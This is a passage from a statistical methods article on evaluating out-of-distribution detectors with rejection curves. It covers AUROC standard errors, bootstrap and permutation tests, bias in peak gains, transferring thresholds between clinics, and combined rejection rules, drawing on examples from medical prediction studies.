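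An area also cannot replace reading the curve at the coverage a user needs. Jiang and colleagues compared two scores for matching disease names to a medical vocabulary. One had the better AUGRC (0.102 against 0.113), but at 10% coverage the other's accuracy was 8.2 percentage points higher, although that gap could be due to chance. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) reports a rule that had a good area and was best when it kept 50% to 70% of cases, but was not the best choice for a user who needed to keep 80%.

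For an AUROC- or PR-AUC-rejection curve, the most important number is therefore the gain at a rejection rate fixed in advance, reported alongside the baseline. If the clinic has a performance target instead of a rejection budget, the analyst can report the rejection rate that reaches the target. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), on identifying molecules, similarly reports coverage at a target error rate. Using a target works best when the curve rises steadily. In the ten-case example, AUROC meets a target of 0.90 at rejection rates from 10% to 30% but falls below it again at 40%.

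The mean gain over the usable range should come next, because it shows whether the chosen rate is typical of the curve. Tau-b should follow, to show whether more rejection keeps helping, and should be reported with the grid, the highest rate and whether the baseline was included. The peak gain and its rate help describe the curve, but they should not be the main result.

In the ten-case example, a clinic that had settled on a rejection rate of 30% could report that AUROC rose from 0.792 with no rejection to 0.917 at 30%, a gain of 0.125, and that the mean gain from 10% to 40% was 0.119. It could add that tau-b was 0.20 over five points from 0% to 40%, and that AUROC peaked at 0.938 at 20%.

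If the predictor has a fixed cut-off and the study compares whole systems, AUGRC belongs in the report, together with the two quantities it combines, accuracy and the failure AUROC. AURC is still worth including for comparison with older work. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026), which tests its models under dataset shift, reports both areas, computed separately within each fold of 1,000 images.

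## Sampling error, the choice of a peak and the threshold for use

In the ten-case example, AUROC rose by 0.125 at a rejection rate of 30%, but only four of the retained people were positive, and AUROC might have fallen with a different ten people. Before acting on a curve, an analyst needs to know how much it would vary between test sets and whether that variation alone could have produced the rise.

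### Why the right-hand side is less reliable

Each point on a rejection curve uses fewer people than the point to its left. When the disease is rare, the number of positives left matters most. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, give a formula for the standard error of an AUROC, which is the standard deviation it would have across many test sets of the same size. With P positives, N negatives and an AUROC of A,

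SE² = [A(1 − A) + (P − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (N − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (P × N).

Q₁ is the probability that two random positives both rank above a random negative, and Q₂ is the probability that one random positive ranks above two random negatives. An analyst can estimate both from the data or use the approximations Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A), which assume that scores follow exponential distributions. Hanley and McNeil preferred the exponential distribution because, for an AUROC of 0.80 or more, it gives slightly larger standard errors than the other distributions they tried.

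For an AUROC of 0.80 measured on 30 positives and 1,470 negatives, Q₁ is 0.667, Q₂ is 0.711 and A² is 0.64. The three terms in the numerator are 0.16, 29 × 0.0267 = 0.77 and 1,469 × 0.0711 = 104.5. Dividing their sum by 30 × 1,470 gives 0.00239, and the standard error is the square root of that, 0.049. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 0.70 to 0.90.

The last term contributes nearly all of the numerator, and N almost cancels in it, so the standard error is roughly 0.27/√P. Doubling the negatives to 2,940 leaves the standard error at 0.049, whereas doubling the positives lowers it to 0.035. The next table shows what happens as rejection proceeds if AUROC stays at 0.80.

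| Rejection rate | Positives left | Negatives left | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30 | 1,470 | 0.049 | ± 0.10 |
| 40% | 18 | 882 | 0.063 | ± 0.12 |
| 40%, with positives rejected more often | 10 | 890 | 0.085 | ± 0.17 |
| 60% | 12 | 588 | 0.077 | ± 0.15 |
| 80% | 6 | 294 | 0.109 | ± 0.21 |

In Pugnana and Ruggieri's bootstrap results, the standard deviation of AUROC also depends on the number of positives. Two of their test sets are similar in size, with 12,533 and 15,060 cases, but 1.8% of the first and 24.6% of the second are positive. The standard deviation was about 0.020 in the first and 0.003 in the second, and the formula gives the same values. On the GiveMe data at 75% coverage, the standard deviation was 0.010 for the confidence rule and 0.004 for AUCROSS. Both kept about the same number of borrowers, but the confidence rule kept only a third as many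 positives. Its lower AUROC also contributed, because the standard error shrinks as AUROC approaches 1.

The formula works less well near the right-hand end. With 8 positives, 200 negatives and an AUROC of 0.90, it gives an interval from 0.76 to 1.04, which includes impossible values. Hanley and McNeil found in simulations that the distribution of AUROC is skewed towards 0.5 when the true value is high. They suggest calculating m = A(1 − A)/SE², the number of independent pairs that would give the same standard error. If m(1 − A) is below 5, a symmetric interval is unsafe. Here m is about 17, so m(1 − A) is about 1.7.

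More complex methods can't fully make up for having too few positives. *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 1* compares the formula with DeLong's method, which uses the observed ranking instead of an assumed distribution. The two agreed closely on most of forty sets of results from drug-discovery software. They differed most on two sets with only 8 and 16 positives, where DeLong's estimate is very uncertain.

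An area computed over the whole curve includes this unreliable end. Zhou and colleagues show that an AURC computed from a finite sample is generally biased, because each case's weight depends on its rank in the sample, which only approximates its rank in the population. In a test set of 312 people, the person in the middle of the order has a weight of 0.69 with a typical error of 0.06, while the last person to remain has a weight of 6.3 with a typical error of 1.3. A larger test set doesn't reduce the error for that last person.

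The AURC as a whole approaches its population value as the number of test cases, n, grows, with an error that shrinks at least as fast as √(ln n/n). Increasing a test set from 312 to 1,248 people lowers this bound by a factor of 1.8, compared with 2 for an error that shrinks as 1/√n. When Zhou and colleagues divided large test sets into samples of 8 to 1,024 cases, the estimates moved steadily towards the full-set value as the samples grew.

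### Comparing two points on one curve

Suppose AUROC is 0.80 at the baseline and 0.87 at a rejection rate of 30%, where 21 positives and 1,029 negatives remain. The 95% intervals, 0.70 to 0.90 and 0.77 to 0.97, overlap a great deal, but this is not enough reason to dismiss the rise, because the 21 positives at the second point are also among the 30 at the first. If the test set happens to contain unusually easy positives, both AUROCs are too high, but their difference changes much less.

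The variance of a difference is V₀ + Vᵣ − 2C, where V₀ and Vᵣ are the variances at the two points and C is their covariance. If a detector rejects people at random, C is approximately V₀, so the variance of the gain is Vᵣ − V₀. This gives a convenient approximation for a detector that is no better than chance:

SE of the gain ≈ SE of the baseline × √(r/(1 − r)),

where r is the rejection rate. Here it is 0.049 × √(0.3/0.7), or 0.032, so a gain of 0.07 is about 2.2 standard errors. Treating the two points as separate samples would give a standard error of 0.076 and make the same gain look like noise.

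Hanley and McNeil calculate that a study needs 176 positives and 176 negatives for each measurement to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true AUROCs of 0.825 and 0.900. They warn that this sample size applies only if the two measurements use different people. Their follow-up, *A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves* (1983), uses the correlation between two AUROCs from the same patients to reduce the standard error of their difference.

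That method compares two sets of scores on one group of patients. A rejection curve compares one set of scores on a group and on part of it, and the detector decides which part. A paired bootstrap handles this without a special formula:

1. Draw n people at random from the n in the test set, with replacement, so that some people appear several times and others not at all. Keep each person's label, predicted risk and OOD score together.
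2. Sort the new sample by OOD score and reject the planned share.
3. Compute AUROC on the whole sample and on its retained part, and record the difference.
4. Repeat the first three steps at least 2,000 times.
5. Take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the recorded differences as a 95% interval for the gain.

Copies of one person have the same OOD score, but the program can safely reject some and keep others because the copies are identical. If a person contributes several records, the analyst should draw people instead of records. Records from one person resemble each other, so treating them as independent makes the interval too narrow.

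To compare two detectors, the analyst computes both gains in every resample and records the difference. *Multi-scale convolution with efficient channel attention improves benign–malignant classification of spinal tumors* (2026) compares image models this way, with 50,000 joint resamples of 50 patients. But a large number of resamples doesn't compensate for a small test set. Only 12 of the tumours were malignant, so an observed recall of 91.7% has an exact 95% interval from 61.5% to 99.8%.

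### Why the usual p-value for tau is invalid

Statistical software usually prints a p-value next to Kendall's tau. The calculation assumes that, if there is no trend, the points are independent and in random order. Tau then has mean zero and variance 2(2n + 5)/(9n(n − 1)) for n points. A curve from 0% to 40% in steps of 1% has 41 points, so the standard deviation would be 0.11, and any tau above about 0.21 would count as significant.

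Neighbouring points on a rejection curve break this assumption, since in steps of 1% their retained sets share at least 98% of their members. If a random rejection removes a badly ranked positive, AUROC rises and stays higher until other rejections cancel the change. The curve therefore drifts like a random walk, with long rises and falls that are due to chance. In a large sample, tau for such a curve has a standard deviation of about 0.5, nearly five times the value that the software assumes. Most detectors that are useless would then have a "significant" tau, which would be positive in about half of these cases. A finer grid makes this worse, because the assumed standard deviation shrinks while the real one barely changes.

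Researchers who look for early warnings of abrupt change in ecosystems or the climate have the same problem. They compute a statistic, such as the variance, within a window that slides along a record, then use tau to measure whether the statistic rises. Overlapping windows share data, as retained sets do. Chen, Ghadami and Epureanu (2022), in *Practical guide to using Kendall’s τ*, simulated 400 records of a harvested population under constant conditions, so any trend arose by chance. Tau varied more widely with larger windows. A value of tau at the 90th percentile for windows covering 5% of the record was only at the 60th percentile for windows covering half of it.

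They also varied the overlap, using windows of 120 observations in records of 1,200. The standard test underestimated the variance of tau when each window started 10 or 20 observations after the previous one, but its estimate was about right with steps of 50 or 100. The retained sets of a rejection curve can't be spread out this way, because each one contains all the later ones.

One remedy is to correct the variance. Hamed and Rao's *A modified Mann-Kendall trend test for autocorrelated data* (1998) multiplies the standard variance by

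1 + [2/(n(n − 1)(n − 2))] × Σ (n − i)(n − i − 1)(n − i − 2) ρ(i),

where the sum runs over i from 1 to n − 1 and ρ(i) is the correlation between the ranks of points i steps apart. Positive correlations make the factor larger than 1. Chen and colleagues found that the corrected distribution was close to the true one in their simulations, and CRAN's *Package {modifiedmk}* documents software for such corrections in the R language.

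This correction is a poor fit for rejection curves. It must estimate ρ(i) from the same short curve it tests. It also assumes that the correlation depends only on the distance between points, but on a rejection curve each further rejection changes AUROC more as the retained set shrinks. Chen and colleagues value the correction because a researcher often has only one record of an ecosystem. An analyst with a test set can simulate useless detectors instead.

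### A permutation test for tau and the gain

The following test compares the observed curve with the curves of detectors that reject the same people in random order:

1. Compute tau and the peak gain for the real curve, as well as the gain at any rejection rate fixed in advance.
2. Shuffle the OOD scores among the people, leaving each person's label and predicted risk together.
3. Rebuild the whole curve from the shuffled scores, with the same grid, endpoint and treatment of ties.
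4. Record the same numbers for this curve.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a thousand times.
6. For each number, count the shuffled values that are at least as large as the real one. Add one to the count and divide by 1,001 to get the p-value.

The simulation must shuffle the people's scores rather than the points on the finished curve, because shuffling the points would destroy the drift that makes the standard test fail. After the scores are shuffled, the retained sets still overlap, so every simulated curve drifts as much as a useless detector's curve should.

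Early-warning researchers use the same logic. *Early warning signals of Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation collapse*, a climate-model study of an ocean current, measures trends with 400-year windows that move one year at a time. It compares them with 1,000 artificial records made by resampling the original values at random, which removes any memory from one year to the next. Southall, Tildesley and Dyson (2020), in *Prospects for detecting early warning signals in discrete event sequence data*, compared tau from simulated epidemics approaching elimination or emergence with tau from simulations with constant transmission. In *Monitoring resilience in bursts* (2024), the p-value is the share of artificial datasets with a stronger trend than the real one.

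The ten-case example is small enough for an exact test. Of the 45 ways to reject two people, three (B with E, F or G) raise AUROC to at least 0.938, the value the detector achieved. If the analyst had chosen a rejection rate of 20% beforehand, the p-value would be 3/45, or 0.07. But if the analyst looked for the highest point from 0% to 40%, the right comparison is with the highest point of each random curve. Of the 5,040 possible orders of four rejections, 21% reach 0.938 or more at some point, so the p-value for the peak is 0.21.

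A small p-value shows that the OOD score is related to something that affects the curve, which may be only the label. If a detector mostly rejects negatives, PR-AUC rises more than in the shuffled curves because the prevalence of positives among the retained cases rises. The analyst can control for this by shuffling the scores separately among the positives and among the negatives. Every simulated curve then has the same retained prevalence as the real one at each rejection rate, so a change in prevalence alone cannot explain a small p-value.

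The permutation test checks whether a useless detector could have produced the curve, and the bootstrap estimates the size of the gain. A study with thousands of positives may find a tiny p-value for a gain too small to justify any rejections.

### Why the highest point overstates the gain

A curve's peak is partly due to favourable sampling error. For a useless detector, the true gain is zero everywhere, but the observed peak gain can't be negative and is nearly always positive. With 30 positives, 1,470 negatives and a baseline AUROC of 0.80, the random-walk approximation gives a standard deviation of 0.040 for the gain at 40% rejection. The average peak gain between 0% and 40% rejection is about 0.8 times that, or 0.03, and one useless detector in twenty has a peak gain of 0.08 or more.

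Trying several detectors increases the bias. If five useless detectors had independent curves, the best of their peak gains would average about 0.06. With fifteen, the number of curves that Tosaki and colleagues drew for each of two performance measures, it would average about 0.08. Curves from the same people are correlated, so the real bias is smaller than these figures, but still upward. A good detector's observed peak is also biased upward, because it combines a real gain with favourable noise.

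Bootstrapping the peak doesn't remove the bias, because the peak of each resample is also chosen as the maximum of a noisy curve. An interval computed only at the rejection rate where the peak occurred is also too optimistic, because it doesn't account for the search over rejection rates.

The simplest remedy is to choose one rejection rate, one detector and one performance measure before looking at the outcomes, and to report the gain for that combination regardless of the rest of the curve.

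The alternative is to choose the rejection rate on one set of people and report the result on another. Splitting 30 positives in half raises the standard error of the baseline AUROC from 0.049 to 0.069, so with few positives it is better to fix the rate in advance. A study of two sites can avoid the split by choosing the rate at the first site and reporting the result at the second. Tosaki and colleagues found their highest mean AUROC for diabetes in Hirosaki at a rejection rate of 24.0%. They could have reported the Wakayama result at that rate, but they chose the peak from the labelled Wakayama data, at 31.1%. The best rate in Hirosaki may be too low for Wakayama, which has more unfamiliar people, but the gain at that rate would be free of selection bias.

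If a study has already searched many curves, the permutation test can repeat that search in each shuffle. The analyst reassigns each person's detector scores, as a set, to another person, rebuilds every curve for a given measure and records the largest peak gain. Comparing the best observed peak gain with these maxima accounts for the number of curves searched and the correlation between detectors.

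Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, object that image benchmarks often set a separate threshold for each OOD dataset using that dataset's own results, whereas a system in use needs one threshold before anyone knows what kind of unfamiliar image will arrive. They recommend choosing the threshold on in-distribution data or on separate OOD data, then keeping it the same for every test. *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion Triage* (2026) reserved one dataset in this way, and its three OOD scores had detection AUROCs of only 0.50 to 0.60 on that dataset.

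Authors who can't show that they chose a threshold on separate data should say so. In *Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction in Brain-Tumour MRI Classification*, Alshamlan (2026) withheld 18 of 1,000 predictions about brain images and lowered the error rate on the rest from 3.40% to 2.24%. That was 65.5% (95% bootstrap interval 41.9% to 87.8%) of the reduction that a perfect rule could have achieved. Alshamlan couldn't tell from the records which data were used to set the thresholds, and so calls the result exploratory.

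### Carrying a threshold to a new clinic

A clinic that starts using a detector has OOD scores for its patients straight away, but it may wait a year to learn who develops the disease. Until then it can't locate the peak of its own curve, so it has to take either the threshold on the OOD score or the rejection rate from an earlier study.

These have different effects if the new clinic has a different share of unfamiliar people. Suppose that OOD scores are normally distributed in each group, with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0 for familiar people and 2.5 for unfamiliar people. In the original study, 20% of people were unfamiliar, and a threshold of 1.64 rejected 5% of familiar people and 80% of unfamiliar people, which was 20% of people overall.

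| Unfamiliar people at the clinic | Rejection rate if the threshold stays at 1.64 | Unfamiliar share of the retained set | Threshold if the rejection rate stays at 20% | Unfamiliar share of the retained set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9% | 1% | 0.99 | 0.4% |
| 20% | 20% | 5% | 1.64 | 5% |
| 50% | 43% | 17% | 2.75 | 38% |

If the clinics keep the same threshold, a given patient gets the same decision at every clinic, but the third clinic would have to examine 43% of its patients without the model. If they keep the same rejection rate, the third clinic's staff have fewer of these patients to examine, but 38% of the people who receive predictions there are unfamiliar. At the first clinic, a fixed rejection rate withholds predictions from 16% of familiar people, mostly for no benefit. In both cases, the AUROC from the original study may not apply, because the retained set has a different composition.

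Rejection rates can be far from their targets even within one dataset. For loans from LendingClub, Pugnana and Ruggieri set thresholds on training or validation data to keep 75% of cases. Five of the six methods kept 85% to 89% of the test cases, and the sixth kept 7%. With 445,912 test cases, the gaps are too large to be due to chance.

Some methods set the threshold from a target error rate instead. *When should we trust the annotation?* uses an algorithm that takes a target and a confidence level and returns a threshold, then checks the resulting error rate and coverage on held-out data. The confidence level allows for sampling error in the labelled cases but not for dataset shift, because the guarantee holds only if new cases come from the same population as the labelled ones.

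For an OOD detector, carrying over the original threshold is usually the better starting point, since it keeps the meaning of "too unfamiliar to predict". The clinic can check the rejection rate without outcomes. With 200 patients and a true rate of 20%, the observed rate should fall between about 14% and 26% in 95% of samples. A rate of 43% would show within weeks that the clinic's patients differ from those in the original study. The clinic could then pause the model or add staff. To draw a new curve and choose a new threshold from it, the clinic would need outcomes from its own patients, including the rejected ones.

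## What a rising curve shows and how to test other explanations

A curve that rises too much to be due to chance shows only that, on this test set and by this measure, the predictor does better on the retained cases as a group than on all cases. That may be enough for a clinic with similar patients to start using the detector. Published studies often claim more, and each stronger claim needs evidence beyond the curve.

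### Four claims that need more evidence

A rejection rate of 20% removes the highest-scoring fifth of any test set, even one drawn entirely from the training population. The rejected cases are therefore not necessarily OOD, though authors often describe them that way. To find out whether the rejected people are unusual, an analyst has to compare their scores with those of people from the training population.

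Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking external validation for the target population*, made this comparison for 10,693 patients at five Dutch hospitals who had a heart valve replaced through a catheter. For each hospital, they trained a model on the other four to predict death within 30 days, then tested it on that hospital. Their OOD score came from an autoencoder, a network that compresses a patient's record and then reconstructs it, with larger errors for unfamiliar records. They counted patients as OOD if their score was above the 90th percentile in the development data, so 10% of the development patients are OOD too. If 30% of the patients at a new hospital exceed the threshold, up to a third of them may be no more unusual than the patients used to develop the model.

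A rise also doesn't mean that the predictor is wrong about every rejected patient. Suppose accuracy rises from 80% to 82% when a clinic rejects a fifth of its patients. The predictor would still have been correct for (0.80 − 0.8 × 0.82)/0.2, or 72%, of the rejected patients.

Breaking the error down by OOD score can show where the bad predictions are. Azizmalayeri and colleagues divided each hospital's patients into tenths by OOD score and computed the Brier score in each tenth. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 for death, 0 for survival), so lower is better. At one hospital it rose gradually over the first nine tenths and then sharply in the last, which suggests that rejecting more than 10% of patients there would bring little further benefit. Because the Brier score is an average over patients, its value on the retained set at a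 10% rejection rate is the mean of the scores for the first nine tenths.

This result is uncertain because each tenth at that hospital has only about 200 patients and, on average, eight deaths. The Brier score also depends on mortality, so higher mortality among unusual patients could account for part of the rise. A model that gives everyone the correct average risk p has a Brier score of p(1 − p), which is 0.032 at a mortality of 3.3% and 0.074 at 8%. AUROC doesn't depend on mortality in this way, and it also differed between the OOD patients and the rest.

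An analyst who claims that dataset shift caused the loss of performance has to show that the loss disappears when the shift is removed. Azizmalayeri and colleagues tested this by reweighting the patients at each outside hospital so that their measurements matched the development data. Before reweighting, Brier scores were worse at four hospitals than in the internal test. After reweighting, the gap shrank or disappeared at three of them, which suggests that differences in patient characteristics were the main cause.

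At the remaining hospital, mortality was 2.7%, compared with 3.4% at the others, and reweighting raised it only to 2.8%. Patients there probably had a different risk from patients with the same measurements elsewhere, which a detector based on measurements alone can't identify. A rejection curve from that hospital would therefore provide little information about its main problem.

A claim that a detector will work in other settings needs results from those settings. Predictions were worse for OOD patients at all five Dutch hospitals, and Azizmalayeri's thesis reports the same pattern for intensive-care benchmarking and for predicting falls. These results make the general idea more credible, but they are not evidence that any particular detector will work in a new setting. *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) compared 24 detectors on 14 medical image datasets. One detector,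 ViM, had a detection AUROC of 0.98 on unfamiliar brain scans but only 0.63 on unfamiliar tissue samples. Azizmalayeri's thesis also reports that existing detectors for medical tables recognise obvious OOD cases but struggle with subtler shifts.

### A flat curve from a good detector

A curve can stay flat even when the detector works well, because the predictor may be equally accurate on unfamiliar cases. In a test that comes close to this situation, Gutbrod and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise surgical instruments in video frames without smoke, then added frames with smoke from surgery. The smoke often covered only parts of the image without instruments, and the authors think the classifier largely ignored it. If so, rejecting every smoky frame would have no effect on accuracy. The same detector might produce a steep curve for a classifier of organs, because smoke can hide them.

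Noise can also hide a detector's success. Franc and Paplham (2025), in *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction*, separate errors caused by noise in the outcomes from errors caused by too little training data. They define regret as the predictor's expected loss minus the loss of an ideal predictor that knows the true distribution. More training data can reduce regret, but not the loss from noise, which even the ideal predictor has. They derive the best rule for rejecting cases by regret and evaluate it with a regret-coverage curve, which has regret instead of ordinary error on the vertical axis.

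In their simulation, the input x follows a standard normal distribution and the noise variance is 0.1 + 0.04(x + 8)². Inputs near −3 are rare, so the model has little data there, but the noise variance at −3 is only 1.1, compared with an average of 2.7. Rejecting those inputs lowers the mean squared error only if the shortage of data adds more than 1.6 to the error there. Otherwise, a detector that correctly finds the gap in the training data makes the ordinary rejection curve fall.

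Across 3,000 simulated datasets, rejection by expected regret had the lowest average area under the regret-coverage curve at every training size. Rejection by total uncertainty did almost as well with small training sets, where lack of data causes most of the uncertainty. With larger training sets, its results approached those of a rule based only on noise. These results can't yet be checked in a clinic, because computing regret requires knowing each patient's true risk.

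If an analyst knows which cases are unfamiliar, for example because they come from another hospital, the detection AUROC helps to interpret a flat curve. If the AUROC is high and the predictor does equally well on the rejected and retained sets, the detector works, but the rejected set has no excess errors to remove. If the AUROC is near 0.5, the detector can't tell familiar cases from unfamiliar ones, and the predictor may still be failing on one of these groups.

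### Should the predictor's mistakes be the test?

Researchers disagree about whether OOD detectors should be judged by their effect on predictions. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) argues that they should. Papers on OOD detection, selective classification and the detection of misclassified cases mostly share the stated aim of preventing unnoticed classifier errors. Yet OOD papers test whether a method can identify outliers, whether or not the classifier gets them wrong. It is also unclear where outliers begin when inputs change gradually, as with increasing blur. And the usual test rewards a detector for keeping familiar cases that the classifier gets wrong.

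They therefore compared methods from all these fields on six image datasets. The target was the classifier's errors, and the measure was AURC, the area that Traub and colleagues later criticised. No other method beat the simplest score, the softmax response (the classifier's highest class probability), across the whole range of tests.

The table compares it with the Mahalanobis distance, a leading OOD score that measures how far an image's internal representation lies from those of the training images. Both use a vision transformer as the classifier. Lower values in the table are better.

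| Test images | AURC, softmax response | AURC, Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides, no shift | 0.0001 | 0.0012 |
| Tissue slides, shifted | 0.063 | 0.095 |
| Small photographs, corrupted | 0.069 | 0.083 |
| Small photographs, with similar but new classes added | 0.238 | 0.219 |

The OOD score was better only when the test images included classes missing from the classifier's training data. In medicine, moving a classifier to another hospital usually resembles the second row more than the last.

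Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, help explain such results. They trained networks to sort photographs into 200 classes, then added images from nine OOD datasets that contained none of those classes. A good score should reject both the OOD images and any images from the 200 classes that the network misclassifies. They measured how well each score distinguishes correct predictions from errors and, separately, how well it distinguishes them from OOD images.

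The first two columns of numbers below are their AUROCs for one network, which misclassified 19% of familiar images. The last two are averages of those AUROCs, weighted by the number of errors and OOD images in two hypothetical test sets.

| Score | Errors on familiar images | OOD images | Both, with 100 OOD per 1,000 familiar | Both, with 1,000 OOD per 1,000 familiar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax response | 0.904 | 0.910 | 0.906 | 0.909 |
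| Energy | 0.821 | 0.921 | 0.855 | 0.905 |
| ViM | 0.806 | 0.923 | 0.847 | 0.905 |

Energy and ViM are slightly better than the softmax response at finding OOD images but much worse at finding errors. Either would match it overall only if there were about 1.4 to 1.5 OOD images for every familiar one. Xia and Bouganis also found that part of Energy's apparent advantage in ordinary OOD tests is misleading. On one OOD dataset, Energy separated OOD from familiar images better only because it gave misclassified familiar images scores closer to those of correctly classified ones, which makes errors harder to reject.

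Gutbrod and colleagues argue for measuring whether a detector recognises a change in the images separately from whether the classifier still works after that change. They argue that some benchmarks mix these questions by merging familiar images with shifted images of the same classes, so that a detector has to accept both. Medical training data are often scarce or private, so making a classifier robust to a new scanner may be impossible. In that case, recognising the new scanner may be the most useful thing to do.

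The softmax response had an average AUROC of 0.53 for recognising moderately unfamiliar medical images, compared with 0.81 for ViM. Guessing would score 0.5. The low score is partly because the softmax response is meant to detect likely errors rather than unfamiliar images, but some of its failures would also matter to a clinic. When the instrument classifier predicted "grasper", its average probability was 79% on familiar images and 94% on images of robotic instruments from another kind of surgery. A clinic that rejected only low-confidence predictions would still accept many of the predictions on robotic instruments.

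Detection scores can mislead too. The best method in the benchmark had an average AUROC of 0.96, and it almost perfectly separated a set of tissue images that differed from the original images in species, cell type, scanner and institution. It did much worse on images that showed a different cell type but came from the original scanner and institution. Gutbrod and colleagues conclude that the method relied heavily on superficial changes in the images.

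Jaeger and colleagues have the stronger case for deciding whether to withhold predictions, since a clinic that turns people away needs to know that doing so avoids bad predictions. Separate measurement is more useful for diagnosis, such as explaining a flat curve. It can also be done before outcomes are available, and its result doesn't change when someone retrains the predictor.

### Cases with no correct label

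Whether an OOD case has a correct answer affects what the curve can show. Every person in Wakayama either develops diabetes or doesn't, so the predictor can be right or wrong about each one. But a classifier that distinguishes healthy brains from those with Alzheimer's disease can't give a correct answer for a scan that shows a stroke.

*Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (Franc, Prusa and Paplham, 2023) assigns out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs a special label, ∅, which the classifier can never output, so any prediction on them counts as a mistake with a fixed penalty. Xia and Bouganis do the same, with one parameter that sets the penalty for accepting an OOD image relative to the penalty for an ordinary error.

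When inputs with no correct label count as errors, a perfect detector raises the accuracy curve by definition. Suppose a classifier labels 90% of 900 familiar scans correctly, and 100 further scans have no correct label. The baseline accuracy is 810/1,000, or 81%, and rejecting the 100 scans raises it to 90%. The rise measures how well the detector finds those scans, and it would be the same for any classifier with 90% accuracy on familiar ones. When the unfamiliar scans have real labels, the rise also depends on how badly the classifier does on them, which researchers have to measure.

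In tests with new classes, Jaeger and colleagues also remove the familiar images that the classifier gets wrong, because otherwise a method could do well by finding ordinary errors while missing the new classes. These results therefore describe a cleaner test set than a clinic would have. For an AUROC-rejection curve, a case labelled ∅ is neither positive nor negative, so it can't form a pair with any other case. An analyst has to leave ∅ cases out of the calculation and report how many remain at each rejection rate.

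### The best rule combines two scores

With a fixed cost for accepting an OOD case, it is possible to derive the best rejection rule. Let π be the share of OOD cases, and let pᵢ(x) and pₒ(x) be the probability densities of input x among in-distribution and OOD cases. Let r(x) be the predictor's expected loss on an in-distribution case with input x. The other losses are ε₁ for rejecting an in-distribution case, ε₂ for making a prediction on an OOD case, and ε₃ for rejecting an OOD case. At each x, the expected losses, up to a common factor, are

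prediction: (1 − π) pᵢ(x) r(x) + π pₒ(x) ε₂

rejection: (1 − π) pᵢ(x) ε₁ + π pₒ(x) ε₃.

Rejection is better when its loss is the smaller of the two. Dividing by (1 − π) pᵢ(x) and rearranging gives the rule that Franc and colleagues (2023) prove to be optimal. Reject x if

r(x) + (ε₂ − ε₃) × π/(1 − π) × g(x) > ε₁, where g(x) = pₒ(x)/pᵢ(x).

The first term is an error score and the second is an OOD score. Suppose a wrong prediction has a loss of 1, as does any prediction on an OOD case. Rejecting a familiar person has a loss of 0.2, and rejecting an OOD case has no loss. If 10% of cases are OOD, the model should reject a person with a 5% chance of error once g(x) exceeds 1.35. If only 1% are OOD, it should reject the same person only when g(x) exceeds about 15. The right weight for the OOD score therefore depends on how common OOD cases are, which a clinic rarely knows in advance.

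In *Plugin Estimators for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Narasimhan, Menon and colleagues (2024) derived an equivalent rule for classification errors at about the same time. It reduces to Chow's rule if accepting an OOD case carries no penalty, and to rejection by g(x) alone if errors on familiar cases carry no penalty. Between these extremes, it works like Chow's rule with a confidence threshold that is higher for less familiar cases. Xia and Bouganis had proposed multiplying a confidence score by a function of an OOD score. That worked well in their experiments, but Narasimhan and colleagues show that it doesn't have the optimal form in general.

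A small example by Franc and colleagues (2023) shows how much the combination can matter. Familiar cases belong to three overlapping classes. OOD cases make up a quarter of the total and cluster tightly around the centre of one class. Each method has to accept at least 70% of familiar cases and at most 20% of OOD cases.

| Rejection score | Detection AUROC | Error rate on accepted familiar cases |
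|---|---|---|
| g(x) only | 0.88 | 15.7% |
| r(x) + 0.2 g(x) | 0.86 | 14.3% |
| r(x) only | 0.76 | could not meet the limits |
| r(x) + μ g(x), with the best μ | 0.88 | 13.3% |

The best possible OOD detector had the highest error rate of the three methods that met the limits. The benefit was smaller on real images. For a classifier of small photographs, combining the softmax response with a nearest-neighbour OOD score lowered the error rate from 0.68% to 0.65%, and it raised the detection AUROC from 0.87 to 0.90 when the OOD images came from a similar collection. Choosing μ requires some known OOD examples. Narasimhan and colleagues also consider using an unlabelled mixture of familiar and OOD cases, which a clinic could collect more easily.

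If unfamiliar people have real outcomes, as in Wakayama, there is no reason to fix ε₂ in advance. The predictor's actual error rate on those people replaces ε₂, and estimating that rate requires outcome data. Either way, an OOD score alone is rarely the best rule for rejection. It is more useful to test whether adding the score to the predictor's confidence improves the curve.

### Five checks

A detector can produce a rising curve for several reasons other than the one its authors have in mind. All but one of the following checks need only the data behind the curve. The other also needs held-out cases from the training population.

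| Other explanation | Check | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| One group's risk scores are all too high or too low | Performance and average predicted risk within the rejected set | AUROC is as high as in the retained set, but predicted and observed risks differ |
| Rejection changed the balance of positives and negatives | Random rejection of the same number from each class | Random rejection gives a similar rise |
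| The detector finds cases about which the predictor is already uncertain | Rejection by the predictor's own confidence | The confidence curve rises at least as much |
| The rejected cases are hard to predict even without shift | The same curve on held-out data from the training population | The curve rises as much there |
| The detector mainly excludes one kind of patient | Prevalence, age, sex and other characteristics of both sets | Rejecting by that characteristic alone gives a similar rise |

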